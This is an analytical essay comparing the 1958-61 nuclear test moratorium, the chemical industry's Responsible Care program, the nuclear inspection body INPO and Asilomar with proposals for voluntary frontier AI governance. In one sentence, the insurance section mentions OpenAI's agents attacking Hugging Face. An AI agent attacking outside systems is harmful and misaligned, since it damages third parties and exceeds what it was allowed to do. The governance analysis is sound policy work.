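At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, whatever other countries did. This put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. Crowds were already demonstrating against the tests, especially in England, as a diplomat recalls in ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty LTBT* (2016). On 22 August President Eisenhower announced that American tests would stop on 31 October and invited the Soviet Union to negotiate a permanent ban in Geneva (dates from Time's *Who called the Geneva test-ban conference?*). The Soviet Union had resumed testing by the time the talks opened, but stopped again in early November.

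The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had now all stopped testing without signing a treaty. The American suspension was initially for one year. In 1959 Eisenhower extended it by two months, overruling the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which complained that it was holding up their research on compact weapons, Time reported. France, which had not promised to stop, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

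Governments could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere from far away. Underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes, so the West wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union agreed to this in principle in 1957 but refused to say how many visits it would allow, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. It feared inspectors would discover that it had vastly exaggerated its stock of deliverable weapons, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

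On 31 August 1961, with the talks still stuck on inspections, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It began the next day, and the United States followed on 15 September. In October the Soviet Union set off a bomb of roughly 50 megatons. President Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", as quoted by Realtime1960s. The moratorium had stopped explosions for 34 months but not the preparations for them, so the Soviet Union gained a head start by preparing in secret.

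Fallout from the new tests alarmed the public enough to force the governments to negotiate seriously again, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The negotiators avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests and prohibiting only what each side could check from outside.

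### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because most of the public didn't distinguish one company from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a program called Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

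The program had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices between them. These specified what companies had to do but set no targets for the results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose how much and how, so using less office paper could have counted. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the program's first decade.

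King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They could compare the two groups because American law had required factories to report toxic chemical releases since 1987, whether or not the owner belonged to the program. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities of about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 were by 1996.

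A pound of one chemical can be far more harmful than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each by its toxicity. They divided the quantity of each chemical released by the amount that triggers an emergency report, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A factory that released two pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 2 + 1, or 3. They then compared each factory's score with the score they would expect for its size and branch of the industry that year.

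Companies in the program were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than expected. King and Lenox found that members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they used a stricter method that allowed for lasting differences between companies, partly because that method relies on companies joining or leaving, and few did after 1990. No version of the analysis showed members improving faster.

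The chemical industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half during the decade, with faster progress after 1990. Members of Responsible Care, however, improved no faster than they had before the program. A member could have cut its pollution substantially and wrongly credited the program. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have done more to improve nonmembers' performance, by drawing public attention to them.

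Members may have looked dirtier in this study because they reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, and its data don't cover preparation for a rare accident like Bhopal. But later research on toxic air pollution also found no benefit. In several versions of that analysis, factories in the program became 7 to 9 percent more polluting relative to the others. King and Lenox think that, without penalties, a code of conduct attracts companies that want to hide behind its good reputation.

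### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in March 1979 similarly frightened American nuclear companies. By December they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), on the premise that one more accident could put them all out of business. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard history of INPO, Rees treats the institute as a surprising success.

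INPO inspects every nuclear site about every two years. Around 2010, a typical team had 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies' plants for that visit only. They spent two weeks at the site and several more on preparation and review. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 (problems serious enough for a shutdown).

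Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. Grades also affected what a company paid to the industry's shared insurer, which required its customers to belong to INPO or prove that they had equivalent oversight. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them.

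The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, backed INPO's private inspections with the power to shut plants. From 1984 INPO's inspectors repeatedly warned of safety problems at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, but the company's response didn't satisfy them. The plant closed only when the NRC ordered it to in March 1987. Operators had been sleeping on the job and playing video games, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. After the shutdown, INPO criticised the company's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

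American reactors used to run about 60 percent of the time and now run more than 90 percent, as Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) noted. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed. Every nuclear utility joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did. In the American Nuclear Society's interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives the companies' own teams most of the credit. Utilities also had a financial reason to improve safety, since a plant that avoids emergency shutdowns sells more electricity.

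### The conditions that mattered

| | Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Responsible Care, from 1989 | INPO, from 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | A small research field | Three governments | 130 member firms at first | Every US nuclear utility (26 in 2010) |
| Visibility | Results appeared in journals | Clear above ground, poor below | Public data on emissions, none on the codes | Inspectors inside each plant |
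| Commercial stakes | Low at the time | None, but very high military stakes | High | Low rivalry, large shared losses |
| Sanction | Colleagues' disapproval | The other side resumes testing | Expulsion, never used | Peer pressure, insurance costs |
| Regulator in the background | Congress might step in | None | Not tied to the program | The NRC could shut a plant |
| Outcome | Held until agreed rules replaced it | Collapsed after 34 months | No faster improvement | Large improvement, cause uncertain |

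The test moratorium failed even though it involved only three governments, because one of them could end it in a day. When the Soviet Union resumed testing, the others could penalise it only by resuming too, which meant giving up what remained of the pause. A disaster did not guarantee good self-regulation either, since both industries organised after one but only INPO gained the means to make a careless member change.

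The biologists managed without formal penalties, but they asked for less than the others. They paused two kinds of experiment for about seven months, and most had no product to release. Their pause also had an achievable end, because researchers already knew how to contain dangerous microbes and the conference only had to agree on how much containment each experiment needed.

### How well frontier AI fits

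Several writers have offered these cases as models for AI. Fountain (2026) presents Asilomar as a solution to the same problem AI companies face, that nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from aviation and nuclear power for groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such work, finds the writing on domestic safety rules quite optimistic.

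Others doubt the comparison with Asilomar. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) notes that scientists raised the alarm in the 1970s, whereas the heads of large companies are raising it now. The July 2026 petition is closer to Berg's letter because it came from employees, but an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic can't stop the company's next training run the way Berg's colleagues could stop their own experiments.

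Six companies signed the White House accord and the AI Safety Index graded nine, so AI seems to have few enough developers for private meetings of chief executives like INPO's. The problem is developers that would refuse to take part, since foreign AI models can take customers from American companies in a way that foreign reactors can't take them from American utilities. France's first bomb didn't by itself end the nuclear test moratorium, but a developer outside an AI agreement would win business from those inside it every month.

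AI development is visible in some places and hidden in others, much as nuclear testing was. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers the objection that software is intangible by pointing to the hardware it runs on. It estimates that, if trends continue, the largest training runs in 2030 will need 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of advanced chips. Outsiders can see a data centre of that size, but they can't see what its computers are doing.

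The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty suggests that an AI agreement should start with what others can check, such as very large training runs and public releases. But under the treaty, the nuclear powers moved their tests underground and went on improving their weapons for decades. An AI agreement that covered only releases would similarly leave companies free to continue their research internally.

Commercial stakes are where AI differs most from the successful cases. In a May 2026 opinion article, Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* examines a recent pause on "mirror life", microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Biologists called for it in December 2024, and it had held so far. The article names five conditions that made this possible:

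- the field agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain;
- no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability;
- the community was small enough to coordinate;
- no state had staked its position on getting there first;
- the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work.

Frontier AI clearly fails on money and on competition between states, and its pioneers want to slow their work rather than abandon it.

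INPO's members competed less than AI companies do. King and Lenox note that regulation reduced competition between nuclear utilities, so a utility gave away little of value when an engineer on loan from another inspected it. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things worth a great deal. AI evaluators therefore have to come from outside rival companies, and few such evaluators exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the growth of product-testing laboratories as some evidence that enough demand eventually produces qualified assessors.

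The nuclear industry is now testing whether INPO's model suits fast-moving technology companies. Nine companies, several of them Silicon Valley startups, are in a government program for new reactors, but only one belongs to INPO's program for reactor suppliers, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Some of the others say they may join later, and one says it is too early to commit. An industry consultant says newcomers question anything that doesn't add directly to profit. The head of the NRC calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", but his agency plans to do fewer inspections.

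The White House accord, like Responsible Care in its first decade, imposes no real penalty on a member that falls short. An insurer could impose one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes a specialised insurer, ideally one that the AI developers own jointly, to cover a few large companies against catastrophes. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, expects that the government would have to require this insurance.

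An AI insurer could rely less on companies' own incentives to prevent accidents than the nuclear insurer can. A reactor accident can destroy the operator's own plant, and even an emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so nuclear companies have a strong private reason to prevent both. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI still had its model afterwards, and much of the damage fell on somebody else. An insurer would charge OpenAI for that risk only if courts or legislators made the company pay for such damage.

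Their shared reputation could also push AI companies to be more careful. Trout expects the whole industry to suffer if one company causes an accident like Three Mile Island. This pressure may be weaker than it was in nuclear power, because customers who lose faith in one company's AI model can easily switch to another's, so an accident may help rivals as well as hurt them.

No American agency can yet order a frontier model shut down, as the NRC did with the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. California's fines are small, and the European Union's larger fines are for breaking EU rules, not the companies' promises to one another. The biologists at Asilomar worked under the threat of a law they would dislike. That threat is weaker for AI companies while the president opposes a slowdown and Congress is slow to act. If Amodei's proposals became law, this condition would change more than any other.

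None of the four cases exactly matches Zuckerberg's position, because chemical and nuclear companies regulated themselves through a shared body. Homeland Security News Wire uses Boeing as its example of a company left to its own judgment. Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max airliner under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The warning is fair, but it rests on one case, which the writer chose because it ended badly.

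The same caution applies to all these comparisons, but the cases can help people design an agreement by showing which missing parts caused trouble before. They also suggest how to tell whether an agreement is working. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because the law required members and non-members to report the same emissions in the same way. A similar duty to report AI incidents and delayed releases would let researchers repeat their test on the accord's signatories.

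Four cases are too few to estimate the odds that a pause or self-regulation would work in AI, particularly since AI differs from each of them in an important way. Even a good record of compliance can be misleading. By the summer of 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had gone more than two and a half years without a nuclear test, but the Soviet Union was already preparing to resume testing.
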